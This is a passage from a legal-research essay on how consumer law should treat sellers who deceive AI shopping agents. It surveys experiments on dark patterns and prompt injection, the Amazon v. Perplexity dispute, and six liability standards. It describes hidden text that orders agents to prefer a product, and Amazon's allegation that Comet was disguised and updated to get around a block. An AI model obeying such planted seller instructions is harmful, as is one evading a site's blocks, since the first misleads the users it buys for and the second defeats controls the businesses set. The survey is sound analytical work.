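| Urgency | Shows timers or limited availability | 50–88 | 23 |
| Sneaking | Adds costs or products without asking | 50–86 | 55 |
| Forced action | Appears to require an unwanted step | 46–72 | 34 |
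| Misdirection | Uses confusing wording or visual emphasis | 47–66 | 23 |

*SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and colleagues, 2025) found people and agents more alike. The researchers inserted nine kinds of dark pattern into 55 live consumer websites and compared five agents with 29 people, most of whom did not notice that the pages had been altered. People and agents both avoided preselected options, trick wording and hidden information less than half the time, but avoided confirm-shaming, fake social proof, forced action and misleading visual emphasis more than 85 percent of the time. Busch was right that agents resist shaming, but the human participants resisted it too, so delegating to an agent may give a shopper little added protection against it.

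The two experiments disagree most about social proof. Task wording may explain part of the difference, because a vague request gives a seller more room to influence the choice. One task in *DECEPTICON* asked for "the best" air fryer without saying what would make one best. In an example of flawed reasoning, an agent compared two air fryers that both cost $882.90 and chose the one the site described as reduced from $1,669.99, because it took the discount as a sign of value or quality. The seller with the invented $240 price hopes for this mistake, and the user in the boot example also asked for "the best pair".

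*Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) also reports that dark patterns affect agents. On TrickyArena, its group of test websites, six agents completed fewer tasks correctly when dark patterns were present. The agents also took actions the dark patterns were designed to produce, such as accepting privacy-invasive cookies.

People and agents may fail for different reasons even when they fail equally often. In the experiments in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people gave in because of mental shortcuts and habit, while agents often missed a protective step because they prioritized finishing the task. A court that used human psychology to decide which mistakes are excusable could therefore excuse the wrong mistakes in software.

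### Whether more capable models do better

Cuvin and colleagues found that more capable models were easier to trick. Across four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-VL model, the success rate of dark patterns rose from 38.5 percent for the smallest to 73.7 percent for the largest. Letting Gemini 2.5 Flash reason for longer increased the rate from 37.6 to 71.2 percent, but more reasoning made no clear difference to OpenAI's o3. With a short reasoning limit, Gemini dismissed a pop-up for an air fryer as marketing and chose a different air fryer. With a long limit, it closed the same pop-up but later reasoned that the message "could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product", and chose the advertised air fryer.

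Li and colleagues found the opposite in newer models. At a low reasoning setting, GPT-5 never bought the best product on the promotional version of the general store. GPT-5.5 bought it in 11.7 percent of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 51.7 percent. A high reasoning setting raised Sol's rate to 90.0 percent.

These findings are compatible if very weak agents make too many mistakes for sellers to steer them. The smallest Qwen model completed only 11.7 percent of its tasks, so it probably often failed before a trick could work. The three versions of GPT-5.6 show a similar pattern. Luna, the weakest, bought a favoured product in only 13.3 percent of runs, but it never bought the best one either. Terra, the middle version, bought a favoured product in 75.0 percent of runs, and Sol, the strongest, in 38.3 percent. Susceptibility may rise as models become good enough to follow a seller's cues, then fall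 as they learn to discount them. If so, the 2025 rates for GPT-4o and GPT-5 are a poor guide to the best agents of late 2026, though they may still be a fair guide to cheap ones.

### Labels, ratings and wording

Many requests have no single right answer, so researchers can only measure what influences the agent's choice. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) measures this for Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each agent saw eight similar products in two rows of four and chose one that would suit a typical person. The researchers randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings and labels, with 500 arrangements for each of eight kinds of product.

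The study analysed the agents' choices with a conditional logit model, a standard tool in economics that gives each product a score. The chance that an agent chooses a product is e (about 2.718) raised to that product's score, divided by the sum of the same quantity for all eight products. With Gemini, an "Overall Pick" label added about 1.9 to a product's score, which multiplies its odds of being chosen by about 6.7. This raises a 10 percent chance of being chosen to 42.6 percent. The same label raises it to 24.3 percent with Claude and 19.9 percent with GPT-4.1.

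A "Sponsored" label made all three models slightly less likely to choose a product. In *CAVEAT*, sponsored products sold well because the label came with a prominent position, and position had a large effect here too. Claude chose the same product about five times as often near the middle of the top row as in the bottom right corner. A warning that only a few items remained had no clear effect on Claude or GPT-4.1 and made Gemini less likely to buy.

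Ratings had a large effect, which would help the bootmaker who paid for 400 five-star reviews. An extra tenth of a star raised a product's chance of being chosen from 10 percent to 15.4 percent with Claude, 16.0 percent with Gemini and 20.3 percent with GPT-4.1. More reviews also helped. With GPT-4.1, a seller who doubled its review count could charge 37 percent more without losing sales. List position and the "Overall Pick" label still influenced agents that received a plain ranked list of product data instead of web pages, so moving to data feeds would not necessarily make agents less biased.

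Allouah and colleagues also had an AI model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the buying agent, with instructions not to invent any features. In three quarters of the cases, sales did not change measurably. The average gain overall was 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points, depending on the buying model, but one phone case's new description raised its share of Gemini's purchases by 23.6 points. Truthful wording that wins sales like this resembles puffery. A human shopper might have ignored it, but the study did not test people, so it is unclear whether agents are more easily swayed.

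### False credentials, injected instructions and first offers

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) tested outright lies. In its simulated market, buyers' agents search for restaurants or building contractors, question the businesses' agents and accept offers. Some businesses invented awards and certifications in their descriptions. Others invented customer reviews or made frightening claims about competitors. The researchers also tested two kinds of prompt injection. One simply ordered the agent to choose the business, and the other was a fake emergency notice that warned agents away from its rivals.

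These tricks had almost no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also had little effect on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, though the fake emergency notice had some effect on Gemini in the restaurant market. But injections often diverted every payment to the dishonest business when the buyer was GPT-4o or either of the small open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-4B. False credentials and popularity claims also won the business extra payments from both small models.

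The same hidden text in the boot listing might therefore win every sale from one agent and none from another. The newer experiments by Li and colleagues and by Shi and colleagues did not include prompt injections, so they provide no comparable rates for current models. Where an instruction appears may also matter. Guo and colleagues cite research by Chen and colleagues in which agents were especially vulnerable to instructions in fine print that fitted the surrounding page.

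An honest seller could also win just by replying first. Agents accepted the first offer they received in 60 to 100 percent of cases and rarely accepted the third. Bansal and colleagues report that replying first gave sellers a 10- to 30-fold advantage. Even GPT-4.1, the most balanced model, accepted the first contractor's offer 60 percent of the time and the third contractor's 13.3 percent. When agents received 100 search results instead of three, the value they obtained for users fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o and 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4.

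An agent's tendency to choose the seller that replies first could complicate a deception case, even though replying quickly is not deceptive. Suppose an investigator removes a seller's false claim, reruns the purchase and sees the agent choose the same seller. The claim may have made no difference, or the seller may have replied first again. To tell which, the investigator would need to vary the order of the offers as well as the claim.

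### What defences achieved and cost

Telling agents about tricks helps a little. Cuvin and colleagues told agents to avoid dark patterns and gave them definitions and examples, which reduced the tricks' success by an average of 12 percent. Using a second AI model to examine each page and point out suspicious elements reduced it by 28.6 percent. Both defences also helped agents achieve the user's goal more often, in 42.6 percent of runs with the instructions and 58.3 percent with the second model, compared with 23.4 percent without help.

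Shi and colleagues gave agents stricter rules to check the cart and the total, and to stop if something was wrong. With these rules, agents accepted the unwanted donation in 11 to 27 percent of counted runs, down from 100 percent. GPT-4o's rate excludes runs in which it got stuck and neither bought nor stopped properly. The rules did much less against the inflated total, which agents still accepted in 75 to 100 percent of runs.

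The rules also reduced the number of completed purchases. When the cart contained a donation, GPT-5.1 completed 9 percent of tasks with the rules, down from 53 percent without them. Some of this drop is what a user would want, since stopping is a sensible response to a rigged cart. In some runs GPT-5.1 did even better by removing the donation and completing the purchase, although the rules told it only to stop. But some purchases were lost with no gain in safety. GPT-5.1 never clicked the banners tailored to the user's request, with or without the rules, yet the rules lowered its completion rate on those tasks from 51 to 38 percent.

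Li and colleagues had more success by changing how the agent worked. Their software made the agent write down the user's requirements before browsing and gave it a tool to check, before paying, whether the search was complete and the important facts were settled. In the general store, the software raised GPT-5.6 Terra's rate of best purchases from 11.7 to 66.7 percent, while similar written advice raised it to only 30.0 percent. In the store with 2,112 products, the software raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate from 0 to 80 percent.

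This protection made runs take about 2.6 times as long and depended on a capable model. With the same software, Qwen3.5-27B, a small open model, bought the best product in only 4.2 percent of runs, and in 22.9 percent after special training. A developer could therefore build a more skeptical agent today, but could not get the same result by adding a checklist to a weak model.

According to *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, supervising an agent adds to people's mental workload, and they may concentrate on one part of the screen and miss a trick elsewhere. This is another reason to doubt that users will catch what the agent missed before they make the final click on "confirm".

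### How stable is an "ordinary agent"?

Agents built on different models can choose different products from the same selection. In Allouah and colleagues' experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one particular Fitbit in 45 percent of trials, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose it in about 25 percent. An update can also change a single model's choices. When Google replaced the preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favoring products in the bottom row to favoring those in the top row.

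The user's instructions also affect what an agent buys. Telling agents to ignore a product's position barely reduced its effect, but telling them to prioritise price made them more sensitive to price and less influenced by the "Overall Pick" label. The order of the words in a request can decide a purchase. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for products with two qualities, without ranking them. In 86 of 100 runs, the agent bought the inspected product that was best on the quality mentioned first. A court testing an ordinary agent would therefore have to choose an ordinary request as well, and the seller and the user would probably disagree about its wording.

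An agent also does not always repeat its mistakes. Li and colleagues identified 19 combinations of model, task and site version in which an agent found the best product but rejected it after misreading or forgetting a fact. In 13 of these combinations, another run succeeded. Susceptibility therefore has to be measured as a rate, and a court would have to decide how high a rate is enough.

A court cannot use these rates to work out how much money shoppers lose. Cuvin and colleagues put a dark pattern in every task except the controls, while real sellers use dark patterns unevenly. Li and colleagues describe their main experiment as a stress test because it used all eight techniques at once. Its favoured products never included the best one, whereas a real shop may well advertise a good product. Li and colleagues also scored how well each purchase served the user, with 1 for the best product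 and 0.25 for one halfway between the user's minimum and the best available. Runs that missed the best product on the promotional sites averaged about 0.11, so the agents were usually not choosing a product nearly as good as the best. But the score does not measure money, and it counts a run as zero if the agent bought nothing.

The experiments also help little with the leaky boot, because most of them test presentation or pressure rather than a simple lie about what a product does. *When Charts Deceive Web Agents* (2026) describes a design that would suit such a lie, pairing an accurate chart with a misleading one and keeping the rest of the task the same. Comparing an accurate description of the boot with one that falsely calls it "waterproof" would help to prove materiality, but it would not settle whether a careful agent should have doubted the claim.

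## Reports from the market: deployed agents, disputes and surveys

Reports from the market so far mostly don't show how often real sellers trick agents or how much shoppers lose, though they might eventually do so, which laboratory tests cannot. By late 2026 several services could buy things for people, but the available figures count website visits, opinions and expected sales, not completed purchases. The documented failures come from tests, and the most prominent lawsuit over a shopping agent is about whether it may access an online shop.

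### Services that can complete a purchase

Amazon has a tool that watches a product's price and can buy the product without a final click when the price drops far enough. KSL's *Your AI can shop for you* recounts how two journalists at the Salt Lake City broadcaster tried it around Christmas 2025.

This autonomy is narrow because the software decides only when to buy. The user has already chosen the product, probably after reading the listing. If a boot sold as waterproof leaks, the seller has deceived a person, and the reasonable consumer test applies without difficulty. The harder cases are those in which the agent chooses the product.

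Some services come closer to that. Amazon's Buy for Me can complete an order on another brand's website that the shopper never visits, according to Total Retail's *Agent Provocateur*, an overview by two lawyers at the US firm Ballard Spahr. The AI company Perplexity makes a browser, Comet, whose optional Assistant shops at the user's direction. Constantin (2026) reports in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* that Meta's new assistant, Muse, also shops at other companies' stores. The supermarket chain Carrefour is more cautious. It lets people fill a basket inside ChatGPT but sends them to its own site to pay, so a person sees at least one page from the retailer before buying.

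Downes, writing for the consumer group Which? in *I'm a consumer rights expert, here's what you should know*, explains that fully autonomous agents are not readily available in the UK, largely because payment rules require the buyer's active consent at the point of sale. UK courts are therefore likely to see user-confirmed purchases first, and these fit the average consumer test more easily than fully autonomous ones.

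### Measured use, stated trust and forecasts

The first two figures below measure activity. The next three come from surveys, including one described in *Report claims most of us now trust a personal AI agent* (Hale, 2026). The rest are forecasts.

| Figure | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Up 4,700 percent in a year, mid-2025 (Adobe) | AI traffic to retail sites | Total Retail |
| Up 7,851 percent in 2025 (HUMAN Security) | AI agent traffic | Total Retail |
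| Nearly a quarter of US adults under 40, 2025 (Statista) | People who say they like using AI to shop | Bloomberg Law |
| 23 percent of US consumers (Visa) | People who trust generative AI to handle payments | KSL |
| One in ten consumers, 2026 | People who trust agents to complete transactions without their approval | Hale |
| 10 to 20 percent of US online spending by 2030 (Morgan Stanley) | Spending driven by agents | Total Retail |
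| Up to 25 percent worldwide by 2030 (analysts cited by Deloitte) | Spending driven by agents | Total Retail |
| Up to $1 trillion by 2030 (McKinsey) | Revenue from shopping by agents | Bloomberg Law |

The two traffic figures have no baseline, so they don't show what share of visits comes from AI. A rise of 4,700 percent means 48 times as much traffic. If one visit in 100,000 came from AI at the start and total traffic stayed the same, fewer than one in 2,000 would come from AI a year later. The figures also measure visits rather than purchases, and an agent may open dozens of pages to compare boots and buy none. HUMAN Security sells protection against bots, so it benefits when retailers worry about them.

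None of these figures measures the share of purchases in which people let the agent make the final click. The one-in-ten survey result comes nearest, but people who say they trust an agent to buy alone may never have let one do so. Answers about trust also vary widely with the question. The survey Hale described had a headline finding that 74 percent of people trust a personal AI agent more than their best friend, which is hard to reconcile with one in ten unless most people were thinking of advice. *Consumers want AI to help them shop, but not to take over* (Sandle, 2026) reports similar findings from European research, with people seeming comfortable taking advice from AI but most not ready to let an agent control their money.

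*AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026) reports research in which consumers rejected about six in ten products suggested by AI assistants. This is some evidence that people don't approve every suggestion. It is weaker evidence that they detect deception, because a shopper can reject a boot for its colour or price without noticing a false claim.

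### Fake deals and fake shops

Just before Black Friday 2026, Manic (2026) published *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time*, which comes close to testing how agents handle dishonest sellers. Manic sent nine AI models Christmas shopping 6,156 times. They bought an "obviously fake" deal in 37 percent of runs, and only Claude Opus never did. If each model made the same number of runs, the other eight bought it in about 42 percent of theirs.

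This test was staged and recorded no real losses, but it illustrates why the legal benchmark matters. If the deal was obviously fake, a reasonable person would not have fallen for it, and a seller could use that as a defence. The credulous-consumer standard would reject that defence. However, "obviously" is Manic's word, and a fake deal can look more obvious to someone who knows about it than to a tired shopper in December.

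The average of 37 percent is also not the rate for an ordinary agent, because a court would have to give more weight to the models that people use most, and the adoption figures above do not show which those are. The ordinary agent would have seen through this deal if most shoppers used Claude Opus, but might well have bought it if few did.

Counterfeit shops are a more familiar danger. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* warned on 26 November 2026 that scammers use AI to copy real shops and that agents often cannot tell the difference. Focal News' *AI Shopping Bots Can Be Fooled by Fake Online Stores* (2026) reports that Spokeo, a data aggregator, found 65 sites imitating 60 brands, including Converse and L.L. Bean. It also reports that when Podqi, which monitors intellectual property infringement, asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Perplexity and other AI tools where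 to buy particular brands, more than 18 percent of the answers drew on a fake, infringing or invalid website.

Spokeo counted fake shops, not agents that bought from them. Podqi tested products that people use, but it tested only their answers, not purchases. Its figure also combines different problems. An "infringing" shop may send the customer a usable product, and an "invalid" site may not work. Podqi's business depends on brands worrying about infringement, and no reported independent study confirms its rate. Microsoft has found that criminals can use AI to set up a fraudulent shop in minutes, which supports Spokeo's claim that such shops are multiplying but does not show how often agents choose them.

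In one Podqi example that is specific enough to assess, a user asked Perplexity where to buy Stussy clothes, and it recommended us-stussy.com as the official site and "the best starting point for guaranteed authentic items". The real address is stussy.com. A person could easily make the same mistake, so the copycat would probably lose under any of the benchmarks. But Perplexity also gave the user a false assurance, and someone who would otherwise have suspected the address might have relied on it. Whether Perplexity should be held responsible for that assurance is a separate question from whether the shop was deceptive.

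There is even less public evidence of planted instructions. The Ballard Spahr lawyers in Total Retail say that prompt injection attacks are becoming more common, and describe instructions that make an agent add items to a cart or send the attacker a gift card, but they do not name a victim or an incident. Some consumer articles also rely on imagined cases. Kiplinger's *Who Pays When AI Orders Something You Don't Want?* uses the hypothetical example of a parcel that the reader's assistant ordered by mistake, with no dishonest seller involved.

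These tests and warnings include no documented case of a shopper losing money or recovering it. That does not show such losses are rare. Someone who receives a fake pair of Converse may blame the shop without mentioning that an agent found it. The buyer of the boot with the hidden line has even less reason to complain, because the boot may be good and the buyer does not know that the seller influenced the choice.

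### *Amazon v. Perplexity*

Amazon sued Perplexity in 2025 to stop its agent, Comet, from shopping in Amazon customers' accounts. Amazon alleged that the agent had deceived the shop, the reverse of the deception involving the six boot sellers. According to the Ballard Spahr lawyers, Amazon said that Perplexity disguised Comet as an ordinary Chrome session, ignored several warnings and released an update within 24 hours to get around a technical block.

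In March 2026 a federal judge in California issued a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues, barring Comet's Assistant from Amazon's site. *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity’s AI Shopping Agent* (Ravia and Hammer, 2026) explains that the order relied on the federal Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and a similar California statute. The judge thought Amazon was likely to win because Comet entered users' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's.

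The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, vacated the injunction on 4 August. The federal statute punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They considered the Assistant a tool and wrote that it is "the user who 'accessed' Amazon's computers" (quoted in Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, 2026).

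How Comet works was important to this result. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the browser runs on the user's computer and requests the page from Amazon. The Assistant then sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on where to go next. The court held that receiving screenshots and sending instructions does not amount to entering Amazon's servers. A court might therefore rule differently on an agent that opened Amazon's pages from its developer's own computers.

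Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling Perplexity's tool "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court left the ruling in place on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the August opinion's reasoning that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

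In the latest stage Constantin reports, Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September. It relies on contract law instead of hacking law and accuses Perplexity of telling the appeals court something inconsistent with evidence from its own servers. Amazon had begun blocking Meta's Muse the evening before, after Meta refused to remove Amazon from the service. Amazon complained that Muse does not identify itself while browsing and appears to store customers' login details. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant cannot see passwords or payment methods.

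None of this decides whether a seller deceived anyone, but the ruling fits the view in US contract law that software is an instrument of the person using it. A seller might try to extend the ruling by arguing that a user who "accessed" a page also knew what was on it. That would be a stretch, because the court was interpreting a computer-crime statute, and someone can enter a shop without reading every label. A ban on agents in a shop's terms should not excuse a false claim in its listings either, because the FTC Act prohibits deceptive practices whatever the contract says.

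### What a shop can do once it recognises an agent

Identification matters to deception because a shop that recognises an agent can show it a different page. A dishonest bootmaker could show people an honest page and show agents one that falsely calls the boot waterproof or contains hidden instructions. A user who opened the link to check, or an investigator with an ordinary browser, would see only the honest page. To see the other one, the investigator would have to visit as an agent, and the shop might need to recognise that agent as belonging to a real shopper.

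An agent that looks like an ordinary browser is harder for sellers to single out, so the disguise Amazon complains about can also protect the user, even if it causes other problems. Van Loo told Bloomberg Law that the coming battle will be between agents and "the sellers who are going to try to undermine them". Concealing that the buyer is an agent is one way to resist those sellers.

Honest shops have good reasons to want agents to identify themselves, because they need to distinguish a customer's agent from a thief using stolen passwords and may want to give agents cleaner product data. Total Retail lists several tools for checking that an agent has a real customer behind it, including Visa's Trusted Agent Framework, Mastercard's Agent Pay and Web Bot Auth from the internet company Cloudflare. These tools do not help the agent recognise a fake Converse shop.

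If agents identify themselves, a deception case could also be easier to win once someone has obtained the agent's version of the page. A seller who prepares a separate page for agents has plainly addressed it to people who shop through them, so the FTC's rule on targeted audiences applies. The seller could hardly claim that the text was meant for someone else. A duty on agents to identify themselves would therefore be safer for users if shops also had to give agents and people the same facts.

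### Decided cases and the question of who pays

No court or regulator appears to have decided a case in which a seller deceived a consumer's AI agent. This conclusion is based on news reports and lawyers' commentary up to late November 2026, not a search of court records or regulators' files, so it may have missed a small-claims judgment or a private settlement. The commentary supports it. Both lawsuits that the Ballard Spahr lawyers discuss by name, *Amazon v. Perplexity* and *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, are about access to websites. Downes writes that it is unclear who is responsible in the UK when an AI platform sends someone to a fraudulent retailer.

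The survey results above also don't show whom consumers expect to pay for an agent's mistake, because they cover only whether people like or trust AI. Several banks have warned that customers may be responsible for charges made by an agent they authorised. Low trust does not show whether consumers agree, because someone may refuse to let an agent pay either because they expect to bear any loss or because they expect a refund but dread the trouble of getting one.

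A useful survey would describe particular mistakes. People might accept the cost of a boot in the wrong size if they gave the agent vague instructions, but expect the seller to pay if the listing was false, and the developer to pay if the agent followed hidden text written by a stranger. Their answers might also change if they had clicked "confirm" on the purchase.

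## Legal argument: the candidate standards applied to the same six sellers

There appear to be no decided cases, so the first judge to hear a claim about a deceived shopping agent will have to choose among at least six standards based on the arguments for each. Courts already apply one of them to human shoppers, and a group of European jurists has drafted another for AI agents. The other four would extend rules that judges developed for people. A seller who lies about the boot would be liable under nearly all of them, but the results differ for the twenty-hour clause and differ even more for the hidden text.

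### Six candidate standards

The human benchmark is current law. A court would still ask how the reasonable or average consumer would have understood the seller's page. The CMA comes close to endorsing this benchmark for agents with its view that consumer law covers their purchases too, but that view does not quite settle which benchmark applies. Malloch and Rust (2026), in *Custobots and consumer law*, a post for the law firm Linklaters, ask whether tests built around human behaviour would still be appropriate if agents mostly traded with other agents. Legal doctrine offers more support for the human benchmark. Tech Policy Press' *When an AI Agent Says I Agree, Who's Consenting* explains that an AI agent has no will of its own in European law, so the person who consents is always the user or the user's legal representative. That makes the user the obvious person for a court to imagine.

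Under a reasonable-agent standard, a court would ask whether the practice would have misled an ordinary shopping agent of the kind in use. In 2025, Busch asked whether the law needs an "average Custobot" test (from "customer" and "robot"). He left the question open because researchers knew too little about how agents behave. Agents might resemble the well-informed and circumspect buyer whom critics have always found unrealistic, or they might share many human biases. An American court could reach this standard by extending the FTC's rule on targeted audiences, but none appears to have done so.

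A weakest-agent standard would make sellers liable for misleading any agent whose visit they could have foreseen, including a cheap or outdated one. It is the counterpart, for AI agents, of the credulous-consumer standard in *Charles of the Ritz*. Nobody seems to have proposed it for shopping agents. The limit to foreseeable agents resembles the EU's rule on vulnerable groups and gives sellers some protection, since they can't plan for an agent that a hobbyist has only just built.

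An expert-buyer standard would expect the agent to read every term, compare every price and check every claim it could. This standard also lacks an open advocate, although a retailer defending its small print would have good reason to argue for it. It revives part of *caveat emptor* ("let the buyer beware"), the old rule that, as Dickinson explains, made buyers responsible for inspecting the goods. That rule never excused a seller who lied. In 2025 Busch considered a related idea, requiring less information from sellers when the buyer uses an agent, because the agent can find it elsewhere. He preferred to require more information, in a form that software can read, because otherwise people's protection would depend on how good their agents are.

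The functional test is the only candidate written for agents. The fellows of the European Law Institute adopted it in April 2025 as part of a set of model rules (*ELI Publishes Guiding Principles and Model Rules on Digital Assistants*, 2025). Busch was one of the four academics who led the work. Article 23(a) would forbid a business from designing or running its online interface in a way that is likely to "materially distort or impair" a digital assistant's ability to do its job.

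This wording follows the ban on dark patterns in the EU's Digital Services Act, with one change. The Act protects people's ability to make free and informed decisions, but Busch thought it too bold to suggest that software makes free decisions. A court applying Article 23(a) would therefore not have to decide what an agent believed. The institute probably meant the rule to supplement existing law. Its earlier interim report listed protection from manipulation as one of eight principles and concluded that the EU's consumer directives needed mostly minor changes, according to the European Law Institute's *ELI Provides Framework on the Use of Automated Decision Making*.

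A defeated-instructions rule would ignore how careful the agent was. The court would compare the purchase with what the user told the agent to buy, and ask whether a falsehood by the seller caused any mismatch. Nobody seems to have proposed this as a consumer standard either, but most of it already exists in the law of misrepresentation. In *Renault v FleetPro*, for example, the English judge asked whether the machine would have handled the transaction differently with correct information. The rule would add the user's instructions, which replace any belief about the boot.

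### The six boots under each standard

In the table, a user asks an agent for the best waterproof hiking boots under $150, and the agent reads the seller's web page and buys the seller's boots without checking with the user. The table leaves out bans that apply under every benchmark, such as the EU's bans on paid reviews and false deadlines. The human benchmark is a person reading the seller's page. The entries for the reasonable agent are based on experiments with particular models and could change when new models are released.

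| Seller | Human benchmark | Reasonable agent | Weakest agent | Expert buyer | Functional test | Defeated instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky boot | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable, unless published tests reveal the leak | Doubtful | Liable |
| Countdown | Liable | Probably not liable | Liable | Not liable | Probably not liable | Liable only if the timer led to a worse boot |
| Invented price | Liable | Depends on how ordinary agents treat discounts | Liable | Not liable if past prices are public | Doubtful | Liable only if the discount led to a worse boot |
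| Small print | Liable | Depends on whether ordinary agents open the terms | Liable | Not liable | Depends on how the page presents the terms | Probably liable |
| Fake reviews | Liable | Liable | Liable | Liable, unless the texts give the fraud away | Doubtful | Liable if the reviews led to a worse boot |
| Hidden text | Probably not liable | Depends on whether ordinary agents obey it | Liable | Not liable | Liable | Liable only if the line contains a falsehood |

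The human benchmark and the weakest-agent standard agree about five of the six sellers, but all six did something questionable, so the comparison leaves out the burden that the weakest-agent standard would put on honest sellers. Suppose an honest shop sells a plain leather boot with the words "comes with a free waterproofing spray", and a poor agent records the boot as waterproof. Few people would make that mistake, but the shop could still be liable under the weakest-agent standard. To be safe, it would have to test every page on the weakest agents in common use.

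The functional test handles the simplest case, the leaky boot, badly. Article 23(a) concerns how an interface works, and the boot's page works properly. The agent reads the word "waterproof" correctly and buys the wrong boot because the claim is false. The invented price and the paid reviews raise the same difficulty, although a lawyer could argue that a rigged star rating is part of how a shop's page functions. These gaps matter little if ordinary consumer law continues to deal with lies.

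Under a reasonable-agent standard, the countdown seller might lose a case over a 2025 purchase but win one over a 2026 purchase. Urgency tricks often worked on the agents Cuvin and colleagues tested but barely affected the newer model Li and colleagues tested, though the two experiments used different notices and tasks. An expert agent could come back after eleven minutes and find the same price. The human benchmark avoids this uncertainty because people also visit the page, and the timer misleads them regardless of its effect on software.

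The outcome under the defeated-instructions rule depends heavily on how the user worded the request. This user got boots for $149, as instructed, so the invented $240 price did not defeat the instructions unless the agent took the discount as a sign of quality and passed over a better pair. Someone would then have to decide which pair was "best". A user who wrote only "buy me some boots" would have given almost no instructions for a seller to defeat. The rule therefore gives more protection to people who write precise requests than to people who trust their agent to know what they want.

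### The twenty-hour clause

For a human shopper, the twenty-hour clause is a familiar case of small print that fails to correct a headline. For an agent, the result depends on the standard. The seller wins under the expert-buyer standard if software could have opened the terms and found the clause. The reasonable-agent standard depends instead on whether ordinary agents open the terms at all, and they may well not. Even a strong model never went past the first page of results on Li and colleagues' large promotional site.

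The expert-buyer standard would also give two buyers different legal protection when they use the same page. If two neighbours bought the same boot, one directly and one through an agent, the law would protect only the one who bought directly. The standard would deliberately create an inequality that Busch warns could arise if legislators ignore agents, with people who delegate purchases getting less protection than people who buy directly. EU law, by contrast, aims at a high level of protection whatever the channel.

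Sellers have a fair complaint here. If a bootmaker writes "waterproof for about twenty hours of walking" in the product description, and the agent reads it, the bootmaker has told the buyer's side the truth and should get credit for it. But that argument depends on where the seller put the fact, and it does not mean that every agent must read clause 31 of the terms. A court could accept a disclosure that appears beside the claim it qualifies, in a place where ordinary agents look. This would fit Busch's preference for richer information that software can read. The seller would still have to disclose the limit to human visitors, who never see a data file.

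The defeated-instructions rule seems to favour the user, who asked for waterproof boots and got boots that stay waterproof for twenty hours. The seller would reply that all waterproofing wears out, so "waterproof" was true. That reply is weak if most boots sold as waterproof stay that way for years, because consumer law already treats a half-truth as misleading when the seller leaves out what the buyer needs to know. The case is harder if the agent read the clause and bought the boots anyway. Under the rule, the court must ignore the agent's carelessness, but the seller can argue that the carelessness, rather than any falsehood, caused the purchase. The court would then have to consider what the agent knew in order to decide causation.

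Under the functional test, the outcome depends on the placement of the clause. An ordinary link to the terms does not impair an agent's ability to find them, but publishing them only as a blurred image or behind a menu that opens on mouse hover may well do so.

### The hidden text

A person who opens the page sees nothing wrong with it, so the human benchmark does not help the user unless the court treats people who shop through agents as the audience. Even then, the user's case is weaker when the agent buys on its own.

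More awkwardly, the standards that consider the agent's abilities could let the seller escape liability for the hidden line, even though its only purpose is to steer agents. The seller would escape under the expert-buyer standard because a good agent ignores the line. The reasonable-agent standard would have the same result once most agents in use had learned to ignore it, even if it still worked on the rest. Models differed so widely in Bansal and colleagues' experiment that the outcome could depend on the date of the purchase and the popularity of each model.

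A court could repair the reasonable-agent standard by adapting a presumption from US doctrine. The FTC presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller intended it. A court could likewise presume that an agent's response is reasonable if the seller designed the text to produce it. A seller who wrote for gullible agents could then not defend itself by arguing that only gullible agents obeyed.

The defeated-instructions rule covers only falsehoods, and a bare order to prefer a boot is not a falsehood. A well-advised seller would therefore delete any invented test results from the line and keep the order. Legislators could close this loophole by extending the rule to concealed instructions. Even then, the user would have to prove that the agent passed over a better pair, which may be impossible if the boot is good.

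Article 23(a) fits the hidden text best, but a court would still need a benchmark because the article protects "a digital assistant" without specifying which one. If nine agents in ten ignore the hidden text, the court has to decide whether the page is "likely" to impair an assistant. The functional test would become a weakest-agent standard for interfaces if the court counted any foreseeable assistant, and a reasonable-agent standard if it counted only ordinary ones.

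Article 23(a) may also cover too much. Dickinson objects that bans on manipulating consumers can reach truthful offers that are merely very persuasive, and can discourage companies from experimenting with their designs. Experiments on agents strengthen this objection, because clearly labelled sponsored slots led Li and colleagues' agent to a worse product more often than any other technique. Read literally, Article 23(a) might forbid such advertising because it materially distorts an assistant's ability to find the best product.

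A court could limit the rule by asking whether the feature does anything legitimate besides steering software. A sponsored slot informs human visitors, and a label reading "brown waterproof hiking boot" helps blind shoppers whose software reads the page aloud. A hidden order to prefer one boot has no such use. With that limit, a court could combine the human benchmark with the functional test, assessing lies by how people understand them and hidden instructions by what they do to agents. All six sellers would then be liable, and the honest shop with the waterproofing spray would face little risk of liability. This combination seems better than any of the six standards alone.

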